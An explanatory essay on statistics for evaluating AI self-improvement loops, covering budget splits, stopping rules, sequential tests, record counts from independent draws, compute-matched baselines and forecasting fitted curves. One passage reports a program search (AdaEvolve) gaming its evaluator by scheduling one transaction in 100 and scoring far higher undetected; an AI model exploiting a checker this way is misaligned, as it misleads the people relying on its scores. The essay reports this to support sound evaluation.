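A researcher can spend money on more rounds, more reruns or more test questions. Suppose each round costs $100, each answer costs 10 cents, and the researcher scores the first and last versions of every run. Results vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the total budget is $12,000. Each row below shows one way to spend the full budget.

| Rounds | Reruns | Questions | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Standard errors needed |
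|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 6 | 4,000 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 5,000 | 3.1 | 0.61 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 0.71 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 5,000 | 6.4 | 0.87 | 7.4 | 16 |

The last column is above 2.8 because the researcher has to estimate the variation from the reruns. For very small samples, R4DS's *Sample size and design for continuous outcomes* recommends the t-distribution, which allows for this. Four reruns of 20 rounds or three of 30 would pass. Ten short runs measure the gap precisely, but at a point where the curves agree. With two long runs the gap is huge, but there is almost no information about how repeatable it is.

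These gaps are optimistic because they were calculated before refitting. The table also relies on reruns varying as much at round 50 as at round 6, which is doubtful if random differences between runs accumulate. I would therefore treat it as a reason to avoid very few or very many rounds, rather than as a recommendation to run exactly 20.

For a given number of rounds, the best number of questions per run is

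n = (s/τ)√(C/a),

where s is the error from a single question (about 50 points), τ is the standard deviation between reruns, C is the cost of a run's rounds, and a is the cost of scoring one more question on all the audited versions. With 12 rounds, this gives about 3,900. Once a run has that many, the next dollar should go to another rerun. The formula treats the errors from the questions as independent between reruns. If all reruns share a test, the part of the error that comes from the choice of questions does not average out.

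How to spend the test budget depends on where the noise comes from. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) traced about 80% of the variance to the questions. Its plan therefore added questions until the pool ran out, and only then added new wordings of the prompt. Repeating each question helps more when the researcher compares versions on the same questions. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives extra attempts to the tasks whose results vary most, as estimated from a small first batch.

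In all these formulas, n is the number of independent questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each source question. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.6 points with 100 problems from 100 sources, but 9.1 points with ten problems from each of ten sources. The pilot that measured this effect took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it is not worth running for a single test. It is worth running when the researcher reuses the result across many saved versions, as in a self-improvement run.

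There is no general rule for splitting a budget between reruns and rounds. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the best split in searches for better programs varied with the method, the task and the budget.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to set the number of rounds in advance and run all of them regardless of the scores. Rules that depend on the scores tend to create the pattern they are meant to detect.

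If scores follow the pilot's logarithmic curve, most runs that stop at the first round without a measured gain would end early, while still improving. On that curve, round 6 adds 0.6 points and round 12 adds 0.3, but the standard error of a gain is about 1.1 points with 500 questions and five answers to each. The measured gain would therefore be zero or below in 30% of cases at round 6 and 39% at round 12. Runs stopped this way would also end on an unluckily low score, which lowers any ceiling fitted to them.

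Reporting the highest score has the opposite bias. If six versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.1 points, the highest score is on average 1.4 points too high. The next version will then probably score lower, and the run will seem to be getting worse.

A stopping rule based on a fitted curve can assume that the score will saturate. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model self-improvement as an exponential approach to a limit. They suggest fitting the first few epochs and training until the model is within a chosen tolerance of convergence. The equivalent for a score is t > ln(A/ε)/k, where ε is the tolerance. For the pilot and a tolerance of half a point, this gives nine rounds. If the logarithmic curve were right, the next nine rounds would add another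 2.4 points. The rule is reasonable when there is already good evidence of saturation, but it isn't a way to get that evidence.

Checking an ordinary test after every round gives it many chances to produce a false positive. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks. It works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis, in which the researcher starts with a stake of 1 and places each bet before seeing the next result. If the null hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore stop and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 20.

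To test the pilot's exponential, the researcher would fix both curves before round 7. After each new round, they would multiply the stake by the new score's probability density under the logarithmic curve, divided by its density under the exponential. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that such ratios give a valid test of this kind, equivalent to a classic test by the statistician Abraham Wald. If the logarithmic curve is right and each score has an error of 0.8 points, the stake should typically reach 20 around round 12.

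This would reject only one particular exponential, and someone could still refit it with a higher ceiling. It also requires the errors to be independent between rounds, because luck that carries over from one round to the next would count as new evidence each time.

Self-improvement research has so far used sequential tests mainly to decide which changes to keep, the problem that REUSE also addresses. *PACE* (2026) proposes one such test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares another, TRUST, with a greedy rule that keeps any change with a higher score, on question-answering and coding tasks. On average, 45.6% of the changes the greedy rule accepted made the system worse, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST. If a greedy loop peaks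 and then declines, the cause may therefore be harmful changes it accepted rather than a limit on what it can find.

With TRUST, the curve also depends on the planned length of the run. TRUST divides an error budget across a preset number of rounds, by default in equal shares. If that budget is 10%, a change in round 1 has to raise the stake to 120 in a 12-round run, but to 600 in a 60-round run. The longer run will probably accept fewer changes early on, so its first 12 rounds are not comparable with the shorter run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) doesn't need a preset number of rounds because it gives each successive change a smaller share of the budget. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence, which may itself flatten the curve, as with REUSE.

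### If five rounds are all you can afford

A limited budget is a legitimate reason for a short run. In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens lists resource constraints among the accepted reasons for choosing a sample size, and asks researchers to state their reason before collecting data. But the claim has to be limited to what the short run can support. All three of the pilot's smooth curves predict 44.4 at round 5, so five rounds of that run could not support any claim about a limit.

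Short runs could support a statement about the gain over a fixed horizon, such as "between rounds 3 and 5, the held-out score rose by 1.3 points, with this interval, on these tasks". An 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point gain requires a standard error of 0.46 points, which takes about 12,000 questions with one answer each. If the gain has a standard deviation of 1 point across reruns, it also takes at least seven reruns.

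In a five-round study, any money left after a decent test should go to reruns. They would give an estimate of what five rounds of this loop usually achieve, which is enough for someone deciding whether to run it for five rounds.

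## Comparing the loop with the same compute spent without it

A score that keeps rising slowly is weak evidence that a self-improvement loop works, because the best score from repeated independent attempts also rises slowly and looks much the same on a graph. Suppose researchers run a system repeatedly without changing it and keep its best attempt. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of two attempts is on average 1.7 points above a typical attempt. The best of four is 3.1 points above it, the best of eight 4.3 and the best of sixteen 5.3.

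To credit a gain to the loop, researchers therefore have to show that the same resources would have achieved less without it.

### How often a new best appears

If we draw scores one at a time from a fixed distribution, with no ties, each of the first t draws is equally likely to be the highest, so draw t has a 1/t chance of beating all the earlier ones. As *A record-driven growth process* (2008) explains, the first draw is certain to be a record, the second has a chance of 1/2 and the third 1/3. The distribution doesn't matter, because a record depends only on how the scores rank against each other.

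Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in n draws, which *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives as

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

That is 2.9 records in 10 draws, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000. Doubling the number of draws adds about 0.7 records. *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) notes that the variance also grows like ln n, so single runs differ a lot. For 100 draws, the standard deviation is 1.9 records.

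Long flat stretches are normal. The chance that none of the draws from t + 1 to T sets a record is t/T. After 50 draws, there is an even chance that the next 50 bring no improvement, and a 10% chance that the next 450 bring none.

### How far the best score rises

The size of the improvements does depend on the distribution. Independent draws can produce every smooth curve that the earlier sections fitted to self-improvement runs:

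| Scores of single draws | Expected best of n draws | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution with mean b | b(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) | Logarithmic |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | n/(n + 1) | Hyperbola |
| 1 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 1 − (1 − p)^n | Saturating exponential |
| Normal distribution with standard deviation σ | Mean + about σ√(2 ln n) for large n | Slower than logarithmic, no ceiling |

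The first row follows from a property of the exponential distribution that *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) uses. A draw that beats the current best exceeds it by b on average, however high that best is. Draw t sets a record with probability 1/t, so it adds b/t to the expected best, and the sum of these additions grows logarithmically with t.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of n draws lies near the score that only about one draw in n exceeds. The chance of a draw being more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n). This formula is a little high for ordinary numbers of draws, giving 3.0 for n = 100 when the exact value is 2.5. The gain per doubling falls slowly, from 0.56σ for the first doubling to 0.25σ between 64 and 128 draws, and tends towards zero even though the score has no ceiling.

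So a good fit to a logarithmic curve might only describe the spread of the system's attempts. The system need not have learned anything.

### A loop that never improves

Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a loop whose changes never help. The loop scores its starting system and N proposals on a fixed development set, and accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current system. All systems are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent random errors. The starting system counts as the first draw, so the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(N + 1). That is 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000.

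If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, 99 such proposals raise the development score by 2.51σ on average. On a 60-task test where the system solves half the tasks, σ is 4.6 points if about half the variance of a score comes from sampling the answers, as in Wang's data. The loop would then appear to gain about 11 points, although its expected gain on an independent held-out test is zero.

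This false gain grows with the number of candidates the loop scores, not the number of rounds it runs. Testing ten candidates per round will inflate the measured gain more than testing one, even if both curves have the same number of points.

Chen and colleagues present these numbers as a reference point rather than a bound. Errors on shared tasks are usually correlated, and if the correlation were perfect, the loop would accept nothing. Many real proposals are also worse than the system they would replace, which makes false acceptances rarer.

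### Frontier-Eng against independent draws

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) is useful here because it reports how often improvements occurred and how large they were. It is a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it. Each task starts from a working but often naive solution. A language model proposes changes to it, and a simulator or similar program scores the result.

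In one experiment, the model GPT-OSS-120B worked on every task for 500 iterations, making one proposal per iteration. The frequency of improvements fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the iteration number, and the size of the kth improvement fell roughly as 1/k. The median number of improvements per task was 7.

*Frontier-Eng* doesn't compare these figures with independent draws, so the following calculations are not from the paper. Independent draws would also produce improvements with a frequency of 1/t. With a starting solution and 500 proposals, they would give 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/501 = 5.8 improvements on average, with a median of 6. If the tasks are independent, a median of 7 or more across 47 tasks would occur about 2% of the time. The count is therefore slightly higher than independent draws predict, but it is hard to see this as evidence of accumulating progress.

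The flat stretches also look like those expected from independent draws. In a separate comparison of two models with three search programs, the last improvement came at a median of 30% to 70% of the way through the run, and the longest stretch without improvement took up a median of 45% to 72% of the run. For independent draws, these medians would be 50% and 61%.

A loop that builds on its best solution could produce the same 1/t pattern if improvements became steadily harder to find, so none of this shows that the proposals were independent. Several other measurements could distinguish between the two explanations.

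If the loop is accumulating progress, late proposals should be better on average than early ones, whereas independent draws do not improve on average. *Records in a changing world* gives a general formula for records when the distribution changes over time. With a steady enough upward drift, old scores soon become too low to affect whether a new score is a record, and records keep arriving at a constant rate.

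When proposals are drawn independently, the average improvement from one record score to the next stays the same if scores follow an exponential distribution, shrinks roughly as 1/√k if they follow a normal distribution, and halves each time if all scores up to a limit are equally likely. The 1/k pattern falls between the last two, so some distribution of independent draws could produce it. To test this, researchers could draw several hundred proposals from the starting solution, measure the distribution of their scores, and calculate the improvement sizes that independent draws would give. The 1/k pattern is approximate, because the fit fixed the exponent at −1 instead of estimating it.

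If iterations were independent draws, splitting 256 of them across several chains would not change the expected best result. *Frontier-Eng* compared different splits on ten tasks, with the best result on each task set to 1. A single chain of 256 iterations scored 1.00, two chains of 128 and four of 64 both scored 0.99, eight of 32 scored 0.97, and sixteen of 16 scored 0.91. The drop at sixteen chains is evidence that building on earlier solutions helps. But four chains of 64 scored only about 1% lower than the single chain, so most of that benefit seems to come early in a chain.

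If the 1/t and 1/k patterns both continued, the score would grow like ln(ln t). This growth has no ceiling, but going from 500 iterations to 250,000 would add only about as much as going from 22 to 500. *Frontier-Eng* concludes that further iterations add almost nothing after about 50 to 100.

### What each baseline can rule out

A baseline is only informative about the explanation it tests, and a loop can beat one baseline while failing to beat another.

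| Baseline | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The starting system makes independent attempts until the budget runs out | The gain comes from having more attempts |
| Shuffled feedback | The loop runs as usual, but with scores assigned to the wrong candidates | The gain comes from noise, or from changes that need no guidance |
| Fixed improver | The starting system proposes every change, and the changes still build on each other | The gain doesn't require a better improver |
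| One larger training run | The starting model generates all the data, then trains once | The gain comes from more data and training, not from repeating the loop |

In the medical loop from the first section, for example, the model writes about 83,000 solutions in each of three rounds. The last baseline would have the starting model write all 249,000, filter them the same way and train once with the same total compute. If this baseline did as well as the loop, there would be no reason to run the loop in rounds.

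The repeated-sampling baseline needs a way to choose among its attempts. If the loop's final system has to answer new questions without an answer key, the baseline can't use the key to choose either, but it could take a majority vote.

A shuffled run directly estimates the false gain that Chen and colleagues calculate, and it does not require the assumption that errors are independent. They found such null controls in 19% of the 90 studies in their census.

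Testing the improver is harder because the improver and the system it works on usually change together. Chen and colleagues give an example in which every improver gains 0.1 from one system and 0.8 from another, even though both systems start with the same score. If the early improver worked on the first system and the later improver on the second, the later one would look much better even though it was no better. Gains can also shrink near a ceiling while the improver is getting better, so a flattening curve is not evidence that the improver has stopped improving.

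To isolate the improver, researchers can start its earlier and later versions from the same system, give them the same budget and compare what they produce. Only four of the 26 studies in the census that claim a better improver do this. One of them, on a system called MetaRSI, found a gain of 7.2 points with the updated improver and 4.9 with the original. More often, studies compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not whether the later improver is better from the same starting point.

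### What to match

Only about a third of the studies in the census give the baseline the same budget as the loop. Budget can be measured in several ways, and which measure to use depends on which resource is scarce.

**Tokens or money** are suitable measures of compute for loops that mostly call a language model, as long as the total includes evaluation and rejected changes. Matching the number of calls doesn't guarantee equal compute, because a loop often includes its history in every prompt.

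**Compute** is better for comparing different models, or for loops that also train. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, estimate the operations in a call as

2 × active parameters × (prompt tokens − cached tokens + output tokens).

Cached tokens are parts of a prompt that the computer has already processed. If a model with 8 billion active parameters reads 4,000 tokens and writes 2,000, the call takes about 96 trillion operations with nothing cached, and half as many if 3,000 of the prompt tokens are cached. Sampling many attempts from one prompt saves computation this way, while a loop that rewrites its prompt each time may not.

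The number of **evaluator calls** matters when testing a candidate takes more time or compute than generating it, as with coding agents that need an hour per task. **Wall-clock time** matters when there is a deadline. Comparing at equal wall-clock time favors repeated sampling over the loop, because independent attempts can run in parallel while the loop's rounds must run in sequence.

Chen and colleagues also separate the budget for finding an improved system from the budget for using it. A loop might score higher at an equal search budget only because its final agent uses five times as many tokens on every question, so researchers should match both budgets.

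Both sides of the comparison also need the same prompts, models and starting programs. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran the program-search system ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. With its default prompt, which contains expert hints, the system found the best packing previously reported for it in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in only one of three. If only one method were given the hints, their effect could be mistaken for an advantage of that method.

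### Comparing whole curves

The result of a single comparison can depend heavily on when the run ends. Xing and colleagues compared evolutionary search with independent sampling at budgets from 8 to 512 model calls, with ten runs per setting. On a geometry problem about spacing points, evolution with an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.102 higher than sampling at 128 calls, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. This advantage shrank to 0.016 as the scores saturated. With a 14-billion-parameter model, whose scores had not saturated, evolution still had an advantage of 0.115 at 512 calls.

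These figures are somewhat biased toward evolution. At each budget, Xing and colleagues used the best of several ways to divide the calls between generations and parallel attempts. One of those ways was independent sampling, so evolution's measured advantage could never be negative. Fixing the division in advance would give a fairer estimate.

The budget can also change which loop looks best. Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary search methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations for each combination. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX came last with a single run and first with the best of 40. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX got its best results from four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve got its best from 36 runs of 22. Their figures also plot independent sampling at each budget, so readers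 can see how much each method adds over it.

Oved and colleagues saved every score, so they could calculate the expected result for each smaller number of runs and iterations without rerunning anything. Researchers with a single long loop can at least do this for each smaller number of rounds.

When the baseline follows a logarithmic curve, a lead in points corresponds to a fixed multiple of compute. If repeated sampling gains 2 points per doubling of compute and the loop is 5 points ahead, sampling would need 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, times as much compute to catch up. A lead that stays at 5 points means the loop saves a constant proportion of compute. If the loop's gains compound, the lead should grow with the budget. Both curves may be flattening in either case.

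### When simple sampling does as well

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple alternatives to elaborate program search. In independent sampling, a language model writes many programs and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the researchers also show the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully. This makes sequential sampling a kind of loop, but because the selection ignores scores, it does not favor better programs until the end.

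The table shows how often the simple methods did at least as well as an elaborate method. The elaborate method was ShinkaEvolve in the first two rows and AIDE, an agent for machine learning, in the third.

| Problems | Matched resource | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 of model use | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten optimization contests | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
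| Ten machine learning competitions | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On the mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues also estimated the chance of matching ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20, and both simple methods compared well throughout. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a difference of one or two problems means little. Still, the results show that ShinkaEvolve has no large, dependable advantage at this budget. In the machine learning competitions, independent sampling did much worse than sequential sampling, which suggests that seeing earlier attempts helps there.

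They also used independent sampling to design agents for mathematics questions, limiting it to 50 evaluated designs. The designs from every automated method scored more than 10 percentage points lower on a later set of questions than on the questions used to choose them. Asking the model several times and taking a majority vote did better on the later set. After ten new evaluations of each design, the estimated chance that ShinkaEvolve's design would beat the one from independent sampling was 0.49. The later questions may have been harder, but the majority vote lost only about 5 points, so much of the apparent progress probably came from choosing designs that had scored well by luck.

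On one mathematical problem, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines stopped at 0.3521 (lower is better). With a formulation that allowed a larger class of solutions, all three reached 0.3482 for the same $20. If a loop and its baseline level off at the same score, the limit may lie in the problem setup rather than the loop.

More search can also find faults in the evaluator. In a scheduling task that Oved and colleagues used, the best program from the method AdaEvolve scored about four times higher than any earlier result. The program scheduled one transaction out of 100 and skipped the rest, and the evaluator did not detect this. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit. A baseline with the same number of attempts makes researchers less likely to credit the loop with such a score, but they still have to inspect the winning program.

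### An improved agent that may not be a better improver

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. The loop tests every rewritten agent on a set of research tasks, with a fixed amount of money for each task. In one eight-day run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two more runs, it accepted two and four rewrites.

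The three runs accepted 4.3 rewrites on average, almost the same as the 4.2 that Chen and colleagues calculate for 99 proposals with no real improvement. Under that calculation, a run would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. The timing fits less well. In the run that accepted seven, five came at step 28 or later, where independent draws would produce only 1.3 on average. But a surprising stretch is easy to find after looking at the results, and the comparison is approximate because buggy proposals received no grade.

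The held-out benchmarks are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that the loop had not used to choose rewrites, and both did better than the starting agent on all four. A loop that only selected lucky scores would have an expected gain of zero on these benchmarks. It is less clear whether the agent kept improving after step 47, because the step-85 agent beat the step-47 agent on two benchmarks and lost to it on the other two.

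They then tested whether the improved agent was also better at improving agents. The agent from step 47 proposed the rewrites in one arm, and the human-designed agent that had driven the original run proposed them in the other. Both arms started from the same system, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one.

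The improved agent's arm reached its final range after roughly 20 steps and the other arm after 40, so the improved agent may have been faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. With three runs per arm, the difference between the averages has to be about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment could therefore have missed a useful improvement. Comparing the whole curve also matters, because a comparison at step 20 might have favored the improved agent.

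### When retraining raises the curve

The clearest evidence here for a loop comes from SOAR, which changes the model's weights. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) tests it on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring from a few examples how to transform colored grids. In each round, the model makes up to 6,000 attempts per puzzle, half of them new programs and half revisions of earlier ones. SOAR then retrains the original model on a selection of these attempts. A program that failed its puzzle can still be useful for training, because it correctly solves a different puzzle defined by the grids it produced.

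Without retraining, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model flattened after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. To test whether extra compute alone explained the loop's higher score, Pourcel and colleagues gave the original model 12,600 attempts per puzzle. This matched the compute for the loop's 6,000 attempts by the original model, 6,000 by the retrained one, and about 5% more for training. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as generating one, but the loop trained on at most 100 examples per puzzle, so training added about 3 × 100/6,000, or 5%. After one round of retraining, SOAR scored far higher than the original model did with the same compute.

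This is good evidence that SOAR's gains didn't come only from having more attempts. However, the baseline may have flattened partly because the system chose its answers by a weighted vote, which more attempts make more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Across the models, the voted answers scored an average of 9.5 points below a perfect choice among the same programs. With a better way to choose, scores from the search without learning might have kept rising for longer.

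The headline scores come from runs that used different amounts of compute. On the public test puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 14.25% with search alone to 36.25% with the full method. But the full method trained it on data pooled from five models over several rounds, then trained it further on its attempts at the test puzzles. Before that last step, training on the pooled data gave 33.0%, compared with 19.9% for training on data from the model's own loop. Much of the gain therefore depended on the other models' attempts, which also took compute to generate.

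The matched comparison also covers only the first retraining. Four rounds of retraining, each followed by a new search, would use about as much compute as 31,000 attempts per puzzle by the original model. A fair baseline would also generate that many attempts with the original model and train it once on the best of them. Pourcel and colleagues found that gains diminished over the rounds, so this comparison matters most for the later rounds.

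## Testing a fitted curve on later rounds

Beating a compute-matched baseline shows that a loop has been worth running so far. Researchers can use an extrapolation test to find out whether its gains will continue. They fit rival curves to the early rounds, record what each curve predicts for later rounds, and then run those rounds.

### The procedure

1. Choose the curves, the rounds to fit and any rule for leaving rounds out.
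2. Fit each curve and calculate its prediction for one or more later rounds. The interval around each prediction should cover both the uncertainty in the curve and the error in the new score.
3. Publish the predictions with a date, the rule for scoring them, and a list of changes to the loop that would cancel the test.
4. Continue the run with the same models, tasks, evaluator and settings.
5. Score all the saved versions together on the held-out test, and compare the new scores with the predictions without refitting any curve.

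Testing a fitted curve on later rounds uses scores that did not influence its parameters, whereas a comparison of goodness of fit uses the same scores to fit and test the curve. The rival curves also differ most in these later rounds.

Kwan and colleagues' six-round SCOPE run is a small example. The three curves below are fitted only to rounds 1 to 3, with the starting score fixed and an error of 0.3 points in each score, as before. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in each curve.

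| | Sum of squared misses, rounds 1 to 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | 95% interval at round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | | 43.9 | 44.4 | 44.8 | |
| Logarithmic | 0.41 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 44.4 to 45.6 |
| Hyperbola | 0.09 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 46.5 | 44.4 to 49.8 |
| Saturating exponential | 0.08 | 44.4 | 45.4 | 46.3 | 43.9 to 49.8 |

The logarithmic curve fit the first three rounds worst but predicted the next three best. The two curves with ceilings predicted too much growth because the early gains had hardly begun to shrink. However, the exponential curve fit all six rounds best.

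This is still weak evidence for the logarithmic curve, because the measured score in round 6 is inside all three intervals. The exponential's interval is almost six points wide, so few plausible scores could have ruled out that curve. Before running the extra rounds, researchers should check whether the intervals are narrow enough to make the test worthwhile.

We can score the forecasts by comparing the probability density each one gave to the measured score. If we treat the forecasts for round 6 as normal distributions and include the error in the new score, the logarithmic curve gave that score about five times the density that the exponential did. The sequential test described earlier would require a ratio of 20. We also can't multiply the ratios for rounds 4, 5 and 6 as if they were independent, because an error in a fitted parameter affects all three predictions.

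The example is also retrospective, so someone who knows all six scores could choose the cut-off that favors the curve they prefer. Publishing predictions before running the later rounds avoids this problem.

### Two training runs that diverged

Cheng and colleagues applied this kind of test to two reinforcement-learning runs that started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One run trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and the training rewarded correct answers.

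They fitted a log-sigmoid law and a log-linear law (a straight line against the logarithm of compute) to the scores up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350. The model's answers had grown longer, so each step took more compute, and by step 350 the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

Both laws fitted the first 200 steps with an R² above 0.99. This is apparently the R² for the average score across five benchmarks, because the values for the individual benchmarks range from 0.845 to 0.987.

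After step 200, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. Scores in the run with coding problems began to level off, and the log-linear law overpredicted them by a growing margin. For that run, the log-sigmoid gave better predictions of the average score and of the scores on the mathematics benchmarks and ACPBench, a test of planning.

The early fits did not show which run would bend. The log-sigmoid had the higher R² on four of the five benchmarks for the mathematics-only run, which later followed the straight line, but on only three for the run that bent. The log-sigmoid also has one more adjustable parameter, so a slightly higher R² is weak evidence for it.

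The early slopes also failed to predict which run would slow down. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the fitted line rose by 6.6 points per doubling of compute for the run with coding problems and by 3.9 for the other. The run with coding problems had the steeper slope on all the other benchmarks too, yet it was the one that slowed down.

The fitted ceilings were also unstable. For the run with coding problems, fitting the log-sigmoid to the same scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

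The forecasts were most reliable for mathematics and less so for coding and planning. With only one run for each training set, we can't tell whether the coding problems caused the plateau or whether another run on the same data would have kept rising. The comparison also relies on plotted curves rather than a numerical score for each forecast, so it is hard to tell how much more accurate one law was than the other.

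### Why both laws can hold for a while

Cheng and colleagues use a simplified model of reasoning to explain why the early fits are similar. In this model, the system first chooses a strategy, such as searching through every case, and then carries it out. After an initial period, its skill at carrying out strategies stops changing, and further training only raises the probability of choosing a valid one.

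The paper proves that when this probability rises from a to b, some log-sigmoid and some straight line against log compute both match the true score over that range with errors of order (b − a)². If the rise is small enough, halving it therefore cuts the error bound to about a quarter. The paper reports bounds below 1% for rises of up to 30 percentage points, although one example in its appendix gives 4.9% for the log-sigmoid and 1.75% for the straight line.

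The theorems assume a single training problem and a fixed ability to carry out strategies, among other simplifications. They explain how both laws can fit the same run, but they don't predict which one a real run will follow later. Even under these assumptions, the fitted ceiling may differ from the score the system would eventually reach.

A calculation shows how slowly the laws can diverge. The log-sigmoid below has B = 1 and a total gain of 20 points. The straight line touches it at its midpoint, where the log-sigmoid has gained 10 points.

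| Compute relative to the midpoint | Half | Same | Double | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the log-sigmoid | 6.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| Gain on the straight line | 6.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |

For a forecast made at the midpoint, the difference to look for is about 0.1 points after one doubling of compute, 0.9 after two, and 2.6 after three. A run in the steep part of its curve may therefore need several doublings, but one may be enough if the run has already begun to flatten.

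### Forecasting a ceiling early

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses extrapolation to compare training methods without running each one to its limit. The paper fits a log-sigmoid to the first part of a run, then continues the run to check the forecast. Every 100 training steps, it measures the score on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. The table shows three of these forecast checks with ScaleRL, the training recipe the paper recommends. The last column is calculated from the fitted curves' parameters.

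| Run | Fitted up to | Checked up to | Share of the total gain made by the end of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, large batches | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 93% |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 90% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, smaller batches | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 90% |

The later scores closely followed the forecasts in all three cases. This is good evidence that a fitted ceiling can remain accurate when compute doubles or nearly triples. But the runs had made most of their gains before the forecasts began, so the flattening was already in the data. The checks don't show that anyone could find the ceiling of a run that is still climbing steeply. They also don't test a curve with no ceiling, since the power law the paper considers as an alternative has a ceiling too.

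The paper's fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours. This cut-off was chosen from experience, because a later one left too few points and an earlier one often let in noise.

The forecasts worked for recipes that remained stable. One recipe, based on the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of the model's answers reached the length limit. In runs with the smaller batches, training typically broke down when the limit cut off 10% to 15% of answers. A curve fitted to earlier scores can't predict this kind of failure, so researchers should separately track warning signs such as cut-off answers.

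A forecast also applies only to the test whose scores were used to fit the curve. In the same paper, runs with smaller batches soon stopped improving on outside benchmarks, while their scores on held-out problems from the training set kept rising. Cheng and colleagues point out that their own tests, which include tasks outside the training domain, are more demanding in this respect.

All these examples are ordinary training runs, and most were run only once. The 2-point margin of error mentioned earlier comes from three repeated ScaleRL runs, which used one recipe at one scale. The same test can be applied to self-improvement loops, but the forecasts may be less reliable there, because a loop may change its tasks, training data or evaluator from round to round, whereas the ordinary runs used a largely fixed set of training problems.

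### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

A much longer test comes from biology. In 1988, Richard Lenski started a long-term evolution experiment with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* descended from the same ancestor. Each day, researchers transfer 1% of every population to fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive.

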